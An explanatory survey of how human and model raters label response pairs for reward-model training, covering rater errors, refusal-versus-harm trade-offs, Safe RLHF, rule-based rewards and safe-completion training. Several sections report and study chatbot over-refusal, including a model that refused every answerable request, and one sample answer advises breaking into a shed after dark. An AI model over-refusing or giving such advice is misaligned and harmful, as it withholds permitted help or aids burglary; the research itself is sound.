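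For the rings question, suppose the passages come from an encyclopedia that credits Huygens. Both responses attempt an answer. The passages support everything in A but contradict B's claim about Kepler, so A wins on faithfulness and the rater does not go on to compare completeness. Likewise, if the passages come from a warfarin leaflet, the short response wins on faithfulness.

Of the 1,220 pairs that the rule produced, 957 were decided by whether the model had answered, 169 by faithfulness, 56 by correctness and only 38 by completeness. A reward model trained on such pairs sees few examples that teach it about omissions. Franzone and colleagues reviewed 40 comparisons that their best model still got wrong on a general test, and 55% of them depended on completeness. The model typically preferred a bare conclusion to an answer that also gave the exceptions. They attribute this to having about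 25 refusal pairs for every completeness pair.

The order also gives priority to faithfulness, which is hard to judge. When four models labeled the same answers, their agreement was 0.38 for faithfulness and 0.77 for correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, relabeling with a different model reversed the final preference in only 1.2% of pairs.

| Rule | Rings question | Warfarin question |
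|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, training labels | B | Full response |
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluation | B, if one wrong name is a slight error | Short response |
| Wang and colleagues | B | No label |
| *Inject or Navigate?* | A | Short response |
| Franzone and colleagues | A | Short response |

Some public preference datasets combine several older ones. If those datasets followed different rules, a reward model could receive opposite labels for the same kind of pair, even if every rater followed instructions.

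### What human raters do

A rule about errors helps only if raters notice them. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this with deliberately flawed answers. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some answers were correct, and others contained one minor factual error, several minor ones, several major ones (such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day against stress), spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers checked every answer and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

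Raters saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. The 377 crowd workers, recruited in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, judged 5,280 comparisons, which included every pair in both orders. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, also rated the answers.

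The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 and gains or loses points with each comparison. The expected result follows the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model, but on a scale where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
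| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, 1025 to 970. Experts rated the short correct answers higher, 1029 to 892. If a tie counts as half a win, these ratings imply that the long answer with major errors would win about 58% of the time with crowd workers and about 31% with experts. When the errors were minor, experts rated the two almost equally, and both model judges preferred the long answer with errors.

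The raters agreed very little. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.08 between crowd workers and experts and 0.09 between experts and GPT-4. Only the two models agreed moderately, at 0.51. The crowd workers' ratings also stayed close to 1000, as happens when people choose more or less at random or call many ties. They may therefore have preferred the long, wrong answers more because they glanced at the length than because they had carefully judged detail to matter more than truth.

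The experiment resembles the rings question only loosely, because a 50-word answer has less detail but doesn't necessarily leave part of the question unanswered. The expert ratings are also imprecise, since 200 comparisons are only about three per pairing of answer types.

Wu and Aji then collected separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language and computed an Elo rating for each. This helped GPT-4, which had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones in the single overall comparison, 1206 to 1096. On accuracy alone it rated the short correct answers higher, 1158 to 993, though it still preferred the long ones on helpfulness, 1248 to 1009. Crowd workers did not improve, and even on accuracy they rated short answers with major errors almost as high as short correct ones, 955 to 963. Separate verdicts can therefore reveal an error that an overall verdict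 hides, at least when the rater can spot it. Someone must still decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to helpfulness.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, estimated how much each type of flaw lowers an overall score. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowd workers marked which of ten types of error each text contained. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking et al. then used regression to predict the scores from the errors.

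Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the material in the prompt lowered it much less, perhaps partly because they are harder to see. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.94 when marking refusals and 0.64 when marking factual errors, and unreliable marks make a flaw look less important in a regression. The low weight on factual errors may mean that raters missed them, not that they considered them unimportant.

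A second experiment supports this. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and did their own, more careful check of a sample of the responses. Crowd workers underreported factual errors, especially in the assertive responses. B credits Kepler without a hedge, and labelers would probably be more suspicious of the name if it followed "possibly". More assertive responses also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more confident.

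Both studies date from 2023 and relied on crowd workers with little training. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used raters who had detailed guidelines and could search the web to check claims. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree. Agreement beyond chance was 0.89 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. That figure overstates how often the raters agreed, because the team had already discarded the labels furthest from the others and dropped pairs on which raters still disagreed widely.

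Raters on this project also wrote a short reason for each choice. About 49% of the reasons contained words related to correctness, and 31% contained words related to length. But the researchers counted both "false" and "missing" as correctness words, so we can't tell from these figures whether raters minded errors or omissions more.

Better hiring has not removed the problem everywhere. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. Evaluators confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other criteria. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written answers that were wrong. The study combines scores with observations of the evaluators, and it is better evidence of how they miss errors than of how often they do.

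### What models do as raters

Noticing an error doesn't guarantee that a model will give it enough weight. Wu and Aji found from GPT-4's stated reasons that it sometimes identified factual errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. The review *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes similar leniency in a Polish study of a professional exam in procurement law. A model rater gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100, even though it had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The human committee had failed all three for cardinal errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. These are only three cases, but they show how points for good passages can make up for a mistake the examiners consider fatal.

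Models have more trouble detecting omissions than factual errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied models that check medical notes against transcripts of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact, removing it from one note in 293 pairs and adding or altering it in 202. A good rater should score the flawed note below the intact one. Eight designs of model rater did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was removed. Guessing would give 50%.

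Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically mostly changed how readily the models flagged notes, and did little to help them tell incomplete notes from complete ones. It did help to break the task into smaller checks, with the model first listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note, much as a rater following the procedure above lists what a response needs before reading it. Still, the more sensitive of two methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Physicians do not seem to have the same weakness. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as errors.

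A model rater would probably find the rings question easier than a medical note, because the user's three questions already form the checklist. The person with chest pain asks for an antacid dose and doesn't mention an ambulance, so the rater must know enough medicine to add one to the checklist.

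## Comparing a refusal with a mildly harmful answer

A response can harm someone other than the user. Suppose the user asks, "How do I get into a padlocked shed without the key?"

The refusal reads: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

The careless answer reads: "Unscrew the hinges if you can reach the screws, or cut the padlock with bolt cutters. Do it after dark so that nobody asks questions."

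The last sentence of the careless answer would help a burglar but not an owner. The rater doesn't know who is asking, and the label will affect what the chatbot tells everyone who asks. Most of them probably own the shed they ask about, but if one doesn't, the harm falls on an owner outside the conversation. So the rater can't choose between the responses by deciding which one leaves the user better off.

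A third, more careful answer would be better than both. It would give the same two methods, leave out the advice about darkness, and tell the user to ask the owner first if the shed belongs to someone else. This answer would be far more helpful than the refusal and about as safe. Raters often don't have such an answer to choose, so a good way to judge a labeling design is to ask whether it moves the chatbot toward one.

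### One overall label

In the simplest design, the rater picks one winner, and a written rule sets which quality comes first. If helpfulness comes first, as in the InstructGPT training instructions, the mildly harmful answer wins. The refusal wins under a prompt in *OffsetBias* (2024), which tells model raters to consider safety first and helpfulness, accuracy and detail afterwards. The prompt also forbids them to answer that both responses are good or that neither is.

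Neither label includes the reason for the preference. If the refusal wins, the reward model could learn that the sentence about darkness is bad, or that any answer about locks is bad. The second is easier to learn because refusals closely resemble one another. A chatbot trained on many such labels may start to over-refuse, which means refusing requests that its developer wants it to answer. If the careless answer always wins, the chatbot learns that careless passages are not penalized, and it will comply with harmful requests too.

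In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case of over-refusal at OpenAI. Raters who knew the company's safety policy well scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. If the policy called for a refusal, a short and polite one scored 7 and a response with forbidden content scored 1. The first chatbot trained on these ratings had a perfect safety score, but it refused every request in the test set that it should have answered.

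The team traced the problem to the mix of pairs. The data contained too few harmless requests for which a refusal had received a low rating, so the reward model got little training in scoring refusals low. They corrected the data before running the comparison described below. A label in favor of refusing the shed question can therefore be reasonable by itself and still teach the reward model to overrate refusals, if the dataset lacks harmless requests for which the refusal loses, such as a question about opening a stuck paint tin.

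### Separate tasks for helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected preferences about helpfulness and harm in separate tasks. In both, crowd workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and picked the more harmful response, and the researchers trained the reward model to prefer the other one. The first batch of data had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

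The shed pair can get either label under this design. A worker would pick the careless answer in both the helpfulness task and the red-teaming task, but in the red-teaming task they would pick it as the more harmful response, so the refusal would become the preferred one in training.

Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so the standard they had learned consistently favored the wrong response there. Red teamers ask for things the model shouldn't provide, so the more helpful response to them tends to be the more harmful one.

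Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to favor help with ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models did this better and depended less on the exact mix of data. The prompt presumably determined which standard the models applied. That works when a prompt clearly belongs to one task, but the shed question could have come from either.

Over-refusal also appeared at an earlier stage of this project, when many of the trained chatbots gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a chatbot can easily score well on red-teaming prompts by recognizing harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes skill.

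The instruction to pick the more harmful response made the over-refusal worse. Each conversation continued from the response the worker picked, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few good replies to harmful requests. The researchers had hoped for a chatbot that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining the problem with a request and trying to change the user's mind. They reduced the over-refusal by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and recommended that others ask workers for the best response instead of the worst.

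The reward model also erred in the other direction when a response declined because it lacked knowledge. In one test item, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One response said it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other explained fluently but made errors, such as giving the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. The researchers considered the first response better, but the reward model strongly preferred the second. The researchers suspect that its training data, which came only from models, contained nothing like this human-written example.

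Combining both sets of labels can also mislead later users of the data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of responses in 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, the public dataset from this work. The rejected response was safe in 87.2% of the pairs, and only 8.0% had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Some of the rejected responses are refusals that lost because they were less helpful. A developer who takes "rejected" to mean "unsafe" would train a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse.

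### Two questions about the same pair

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University had raters check each response in a pair against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe or unsafe. The raters then chose the more helpful response and, separately, the less harmful one.

The careless answer wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on harmlessness. The refusal also gets a "safe" mark. The careless answer might get a "safe" or "unsafe" mark, depending on whether the rater thinks the sentence about darkness encourages burglary.

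Dai and colleagues train two models on these labels. The reward model learns from the helpfulness choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. The cost model learns from the harmlessness choices in the same way, giving higher scores to more harmful responses. It also learns from the safety marks, which push scores above 0 for unsafe responses and below 0 for safe ones. They then train the chatbot to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a limit.

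To enforce the limit, the method adds a weight λ, which sets how much a point of cost counts against a point of reward. Apart from a scaling factor, the chatbot maximizes

R − λ × C

where R is the reward and C is the cost. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. With invented scores for the three shed responses, the preferred response changes as λ grows:

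| Response | R | C | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1 | −2 | −0.6 | 1 | **7** |
| Careless answer | 2 | 0.5 | **1.9** | 1.5 | 0 |
| Careful answer | 1.5 | −1 | 1.7 | **2.5** | 5.5 |

The careful answer scores highest for any λ between 1/3 and 2.5, although no rater compared it with the other two. The main advantage of asking two questions is that the labels record what was good about each response, so training can favor a new response that combines those strengths.

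The table also shows why a fixed weight is risky. Dai and colleagues tried seven, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the middle ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

After three rounds of training, the share of the chatbot's responses that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on a test set with many dangerous prompts. Raters also found the final chatbot more helpful than the original.

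One weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost, so a chatbot could stay within it by over-refusing some prompts and answering others carelessly. With the invented scores and a limit of 0, one refusal with a cost of −2 would offset four careless answers with a cost of 0.5 each. Dai and colleagues set the limit at −3 in the second and third rounds, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method also gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained chatbot is to satisfy the constraint.

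Raters seemed to find two narrow questions easier than one broad one. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness choices and 66.53% of harmlessness choices, but on only 61.65% when asked for a single overall preference. This higher agreement may not generalize. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset from the same research program, raters also answered the two questions separately but agreed on only 62.39% and 60.91% of choices, about the same as for the single overall preference. They agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an individual response was safe.

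*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a larger dataset, with 166,800 preference labels, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. In an example from its helpfulness guidelines, a user wants to injure someone with sulfuric acid, and a refusal that includes an explanation and first-aid advice beats "Sorry, I can't help you." *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version of the method for models that also process images, is stricter. Its model raters must ignore ethics when scoring helpfulness and give 0 to a refusal without an explanation. Under that rule, the bare refusal of the shed question would get the lowest possible score for helpfulness but probably win on harmlessness.

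Ji and colleagues also collected a single overall preference for their pairs, and compared training on it with training on the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. For three small open models, training on the separate labels beat the starting model on helpfulness in 87.3% to 87.8% of comparisons, against 81.4% to 84.3% for the single label. On harmlessness, the ranges were 86.5% to 94.0% for the separate labels and 86.1% to 88.6% for the single label. The training method changed along with the labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

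The second question matters most when its answer differs from the first. Ji and colleagues don't report how often that happens, but two later papers estimate it indirectly with reward models. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model ranked two responses the same way only 26.0% of the time on prompts from HH-RLHF and 26.1% on prompts from BeaverTails. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found conflicts in 50% to 60% of the pairs its method picked from PKU-SafeRLHF, but the method tends to pick conflicting pairs. Conflicts seem common on such prompts, though counting them in the human labels could give a different figure.

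A harmlessness label doesn't have to favor refusals. In the audit *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), a classifier labeled only 19% of the harmless responses in BeaverTails unhelpful.

### Written rules that rank refusals

Developers can also avoid asking raters to weigh helpfulness against harm. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness and had a model judge harmlessness using written principles. Mu and colleagues consider principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" too general, because the model must still decide what counts as harm. They had seen the same problem with human raters. When users were at risk of self-harm, some raters favored responses that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

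Their alternative, Rule-Based Rewards, begins with a policy that sorts requests by topic and category. Each category calls for one of three kinds of response: a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help; a soft refusal, which declines with more care, for example by acknowledging a distressed user's feelings; or compliance. Rules then rank the possible responses within each kind. In simplified form, two of the rankings are:

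| The policy calls for | Ideal | Less good | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard refusal | Refuses without judging the user | Refuses and scolds the user | Complies |
| Compliance | Complies and is helpful | Complies but is unhelpful | Does not comply |

The label for the shed pair depends entirely on how the policy classifies the question. If the question counts as a request for criminal advice, the refusal is ideal and the careless answer is unacceptable. If it counts as an ordinary household question, the ratings are reversed. In these simplified rankings, the sentence about darkness doesn't change an answer's rating when the policy calls for compliance.

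A language model applies the rules by estimating the probability that simple statements are true of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". The chatbot's total reward is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, plus a weighted sum of these probabilities. The developers choose the weights so that a response in a better tier scores at least 1 point higher than one in a worse tier. If the policy calls for a refusal, but the helpfulness model gives the careless answer 2 and the refusal −1, the rules must add at least 4 points more to the refusal than to the careless answer.

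This takes little human labeling. The researchers labeled 518 responses by hand to tune the instructions for the grading model, and generated the comparisons for setting the weights automatically. They then compared three chatbots. Members of the team judged the responses without knowing which chatbot had written them:

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Requests answered when they should be |
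|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human safety ratings produced the safest chatbot but also the most over-refusal, even after the team had corrected the data. Using the rules instead made the chatbot slightly less safe and removed most of the over-refusal. The first row overstates the helpfulness-only chatbot's safety, because most of the test requests deserved an answer. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, automatic grading found that the helpfulness-only chatbot avoided forbidden content only 69.3% of the time, compared with 99.8% with human ratings and 96.0% with the rules.

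The rules depend on a capable grading model. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the simple statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more. The mix of prompts also mattered, as it had for Bai and colleagues. A larger share of requests that called for refusal made the chatbot safer but more likely to over-refuse.

A better grader would not help with the shed question, because the policy has to classify it before anyone has seen a response. Everyone who asks it gets the same kind of reply, whether they own the shed or plan to burgle it.

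### Scoring the output instead of the choice to refuse

OpenAI later changed its approach for this reason. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how training a chatbot to sort requests can fail. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained in that way, for technical details on setting off fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

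Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the response itself. One model rates its safety s from 0, for a severe violation of the policy, to 1, for full compliance. Another rates its helpfulness h from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving a clear reason for declining and suggesting safe alternatives. The reward is the product, h × s. With invented scores, the shed responses might come out as follows:

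| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that suggests a locksmith | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Careless answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Careful answer | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |

There is no longer a comparison between refusing and answering. A refusal is a safe but not very helpful response, and the careful answer easily beats it. A chatbot that tries various responses in training will get a higher reward by removing the sentence about darkness than by refusing.

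The product penalizes mild harm only lightly. In the table, the careless answer beats the bare refusal if its safety score is above 0.11, and the locksmith suggestion if its safety score is above 0.44. Only a severe violation, with a safety score of 0, is certain to have a product of 0. The result for a pair like this one therefore depends on how the policy defines a violation.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to focus on whether a response would make harmful action materially easier. In the paper's example, the chatbot may answer a question about the most effective strategies of car thieves with a broad overview of well-known methods. If a user states an intention to do harm, the chatbot should refuse to give even information that it would otherwise provide.

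Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3. Automatic graders rated the experimental model with safe-completion training safer than the other on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the rest. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on these ambiguous requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

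GPT-5's unsafe responses were also milder than o3's. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The helpfulness gains should be interpreted more cautiously. On malicious requests, the experimental model scored more than a point higher than its counterpart on a scale from 1 to 4. On that scale, a hard refusal scores 1 by definition, and a response that offers safety education without helping with the task scores 2. A model that learns to add safety education to its refusals will gain a point whether or not users value the addition.

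OpenAI's Model Spec, its formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), matches this approach. The October 2025 version instructs models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe completion (OpenAI, 2025), so a refusal is an exception that needs a reason. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues cite its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference for responses that comply with policy and are also more helpful. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing line of research trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

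### How people rate refusals

Hosking and colleagues found that raters dislike refusals of reasonable requests. The best evidence on riskier requests comes from Yuan and colleagues, who showed human reviewers pairs of responses to 2,000 real prompts about illegal behavior. Each pair had three to five reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy and so judged safety by their own standards.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
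|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The reviewers also favored the models with safe-completion training when asked which response better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm. This supports the automatic results, because the reviewers' judgment doesn't depend on a scale that penalizes refusals.

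The study is less informative about a pair like the shed responses because it compares whole models, whose responses differ in many ways, and because its reviewers judged answers to other people's questions. Reviewers may resent a refusal less than someone locked out of their own shed would, but more than someone whose shed was burgled.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons that recent models gave for not complying. Of the refusals, 70% gave ethical reasons, 6% referred to policy, and 23% gave no reason. An ethical explanation is more informative than a bare refusal, but it can sound like the judgmental language that the Rule-Based Rewards penalize. A rater who compares a refusal with a careless answer may therefore be reacting to the refusal's judgmental wording as much as to the missing help.

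Researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Suppose a chatbot declines to explain how to open the shed but suggests calling a locksmith. Under the definitions in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), this is a refusal because the response withholds the information the user asked for. It would be a soft refusal, level 2, on the five-level severity scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). On the scale of Yuan and colleagues, it could score 3 out of 4 for helpfulness, since a locksmith would get the user into the shed. Two teams could therefore measure very different rates of over-refusal in the same chatbot.

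## Labeling pairs in which both responses are unacceptable

In the earlier example, a parent asks about a painkiller for a small child. One response gives an adult dose, and the other recommends a folk remedy and advises against calling a doctor. A rater who considers the overdose more dangerous will label the folk remedy as better. That comparison is correct, but its label has the same form in the training data as one that ranks an excellent answer above a good one.

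This label trains the reward model to score the folk remedy above the adult dose, but the model may also learn something more general, such as that advice against calling a doctor tends to win. A good answer would explain that the dose depends on the child's weight and send the parent to the package leaflet or a pharmacist. Neither response resembles that answer, so the label doesn't train the reward model to score it above either of them.

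### Why comparisons can't show what is good enough

Because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the reward gap, adding the same constant c to the scores r1 and r2 of both responses leaves the probability that raters prefer the first unchanged:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−((r1 + c) − (r2 + c)))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

The formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the folk remedy to the adult dose whether the two responses score −4 and −5 or 5 and 4. Raters could compare any number of answers to the parent's question with one another, and their labels still couldn't show whether the scores should all be high or all low.

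The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. The zero point that Ouyang and colleagues chose doesn't fix this, because it shifted the scores for every prompt by the same amount. A good answer to one prompt and a dangerous answer to another could still both score 0.

For a chatbot that has to answer every prompt, the missing constant does no harm by itself. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible chatbot gives each response a probability proportional to

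(probability under the starting model) × exp(score / β)

Adding c to every score for a prompt multiplies all these quantities by exp(c / β), but the probabilities stay the same once we rescale them to add up to 1. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this shift does change how far each response lies above or below a fixed standard. Scores can therefore fit the preference labels perfectly without showing whether anyone would be satisfied with the preferred response.

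The constant matters when a system can do something other than answer, such as refer the parent to a pharmacist, because the system must then determine whether its best response is good enough. It also matters in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, even if all of them are bad.

### Naming the lesser evil anyway

The easiest option is to ask labelers to pick the better response anyway. The label is still informative, since a chatbot that can't yet answer the parent well should at least avoid the more dangerous answer.

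Meta kept such pairs when it trained the chatbot described in *Llama 2* (2023). For the safety data, raters wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe responses, chose the better of two responses, and recorded which were safe:

| Safety of the two responses | Share of the safety data |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 47% |
| Only the preferred one safe | 18% |
| Both unsafe | 35% |

Meta excluded pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, assuming that people will also find the safer response better. Both responses were still unsafe in more than a third of the remaining pairs, and the usual training rule raises the preferred response's score above the other's.

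Meta used the safety marks to compensate. It added a second error term that trained the reward model to recognize whether each response was safe, much as Dai and colleagues later used safety marks to set the zero point of their cost model. The share of unsafe responses that Meta's reward model recognized rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy at picking the preferred response in a pair barely changed. Testing the model only on pairs would have missed most of this improvement.

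### Evidence on training with bad pairs

Two studies disagree about whether pairs of poor responses make worse training data. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had a language model score responses from 0 to 9 and built pairs from the scores. They grouped the pairs by the winner's score and trained a model with DPO on each group. The score gaps between winner and loser had the same distribution in every group, so one group might contain a pair scoring 9 and 7 where another had a pair scoring 3 and 1. Training on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 gave a benchmark average 9.35 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than training on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less.

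Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concluded that the absolute quality of a pair has only a slight effect, much weaker than that of the score difference. Their paper, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, is mainly about pairs with similar scores. They trained two models with DPO, once on pairs of good responses and once on pairs of bad ones, and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo.

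| | He and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference within a pair | Positive, matched across groups | None |
| Pairs per training run | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Benchmarks | Six | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Advantage of high-quality pairs | 9.35 points | −1.24 points (LLaMA-3-8B), +0.49 points (Mistral-7B) |

The most likely explanation is the one in the first row. Pang and colleagues chose pairs with identical scores to isolate absolute quality, but this also removed most of what DPO learns from. If two responses are equally good, calling one of them the winner teaches the model little at any level of quality. The LLaMA model's win rate fell from 10.19% before training to 6.34% after training on one group and 7.58% after training on the other. The runs were also small, and differences of about a point are no larger than many of the standard errors the paper reports for its main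 results.

The result from He and colleagues is therefore the better guide when one response is less bad than the other. Its size should be interpreted cautiously, because it compares the two extremes. When they improved a more ordinary dataset of 14,000 pairs step by step, switching to higher-scoring responses raised the average only from 42.60 to 43.96. Their lowest group also includes winners that scored 6 out of 9, which are mediocre but not necessarily unacceptable. Neither study compared training with truly unacceptable pairs to training without them.

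### Declining to name a winner

A neither-valid label lets raters report that both responses are too bad for choosing a winner to be worthwhile. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered it alongside six labels for choosing a winner. Otherwise, they made raters choose, to discourage them from staying neutral and to make them look closely at small differences.

The guidelines for the larger dataset that followed, HelpSteer3-Preference, set out when the label applies:

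- Both responses must have a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 for overall helpfulness. A 2 means that the response mostly misses what the user wanted but is still useful in a small way.
- Raters should choose the label if neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer.
- The label is only for egregious failures. If both responses do what the prompt asked without a critical error, the rater must pick one, however much they could be improved.

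A pair would qualify if one response to the rings question said that only Saturn has rings, credited Galileo and described the rings as iron, while the other explained how to measure a finger for a wedding ring. Responses A and B would not qualify, because B gets two of the three parts right. The painkiller pair would receive no label, since the guidelines exclude requests for medical advice.

Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference and dropped the pair if any rater marked it neither-valid. This rule keeps most pairs with two unacceptable responses out of the training data, but it is strict, especially for pairs with more raters. If each rater has a 20% chance of marking a borderline pair neither-valid, three raters will remove it 49% of the time and five raters 67% of the time. One careless rater can also remove a pair that the other four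 found easy to judge.

Dropping pairs in which both responses are unacceptable also removes examples of the prompts that the chatbots answer badly, since raters reject both responses most often on those prompts. The reward model is then trained without any record of these rejections.

### Writing or editing an acceptable response

The rater can instead supply a good response, either by writing a new one or by correcting one of the two. For the parent's question, the rater could replace the adult dose with an explanation of how the dose depends on weight. The new response is better than both originals, so it adds two labeled pairs. The reward model's scores still have no fixed zero, but its training data now include a response that is better than the folk remedy.

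The main drawback is the labor, especially for a question like the parent's, which calls for someone who knows about children's medicines. Handwritten answers are also not always better. Meta's team examined 180 examples for *Llama 2* and found that a model trained on handwritten answers often produced responses as good as the handwritten ones. The team concluded that it could shift effort from writing answers to comparing them. People should have a larger advantage over the model on prompts where it has just failed twice, but the team did not examine those prompts separately.

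Another risk is that the chatbot learns where the winners come from instead of what makes them good. He and colleagues built one dataset in which every winner came from other models and every loser came from the model they were training. After training on it, the model averaged 15.88 on three benchmarks, compared with 29.39 when winners and losers each came from a mixture of sources. They suspect that the model had learned superficial differences between the sources. Models wrote the winners in that dataset, but the same shortcut exists if a rater's rewritten answer wins every time. Editing the chatbot's own response probably reduces the risk, because the two versions share most of their wording.

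### Marking each response good or bad

A rater can also judge each response by itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to train a chatbot on such labels. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

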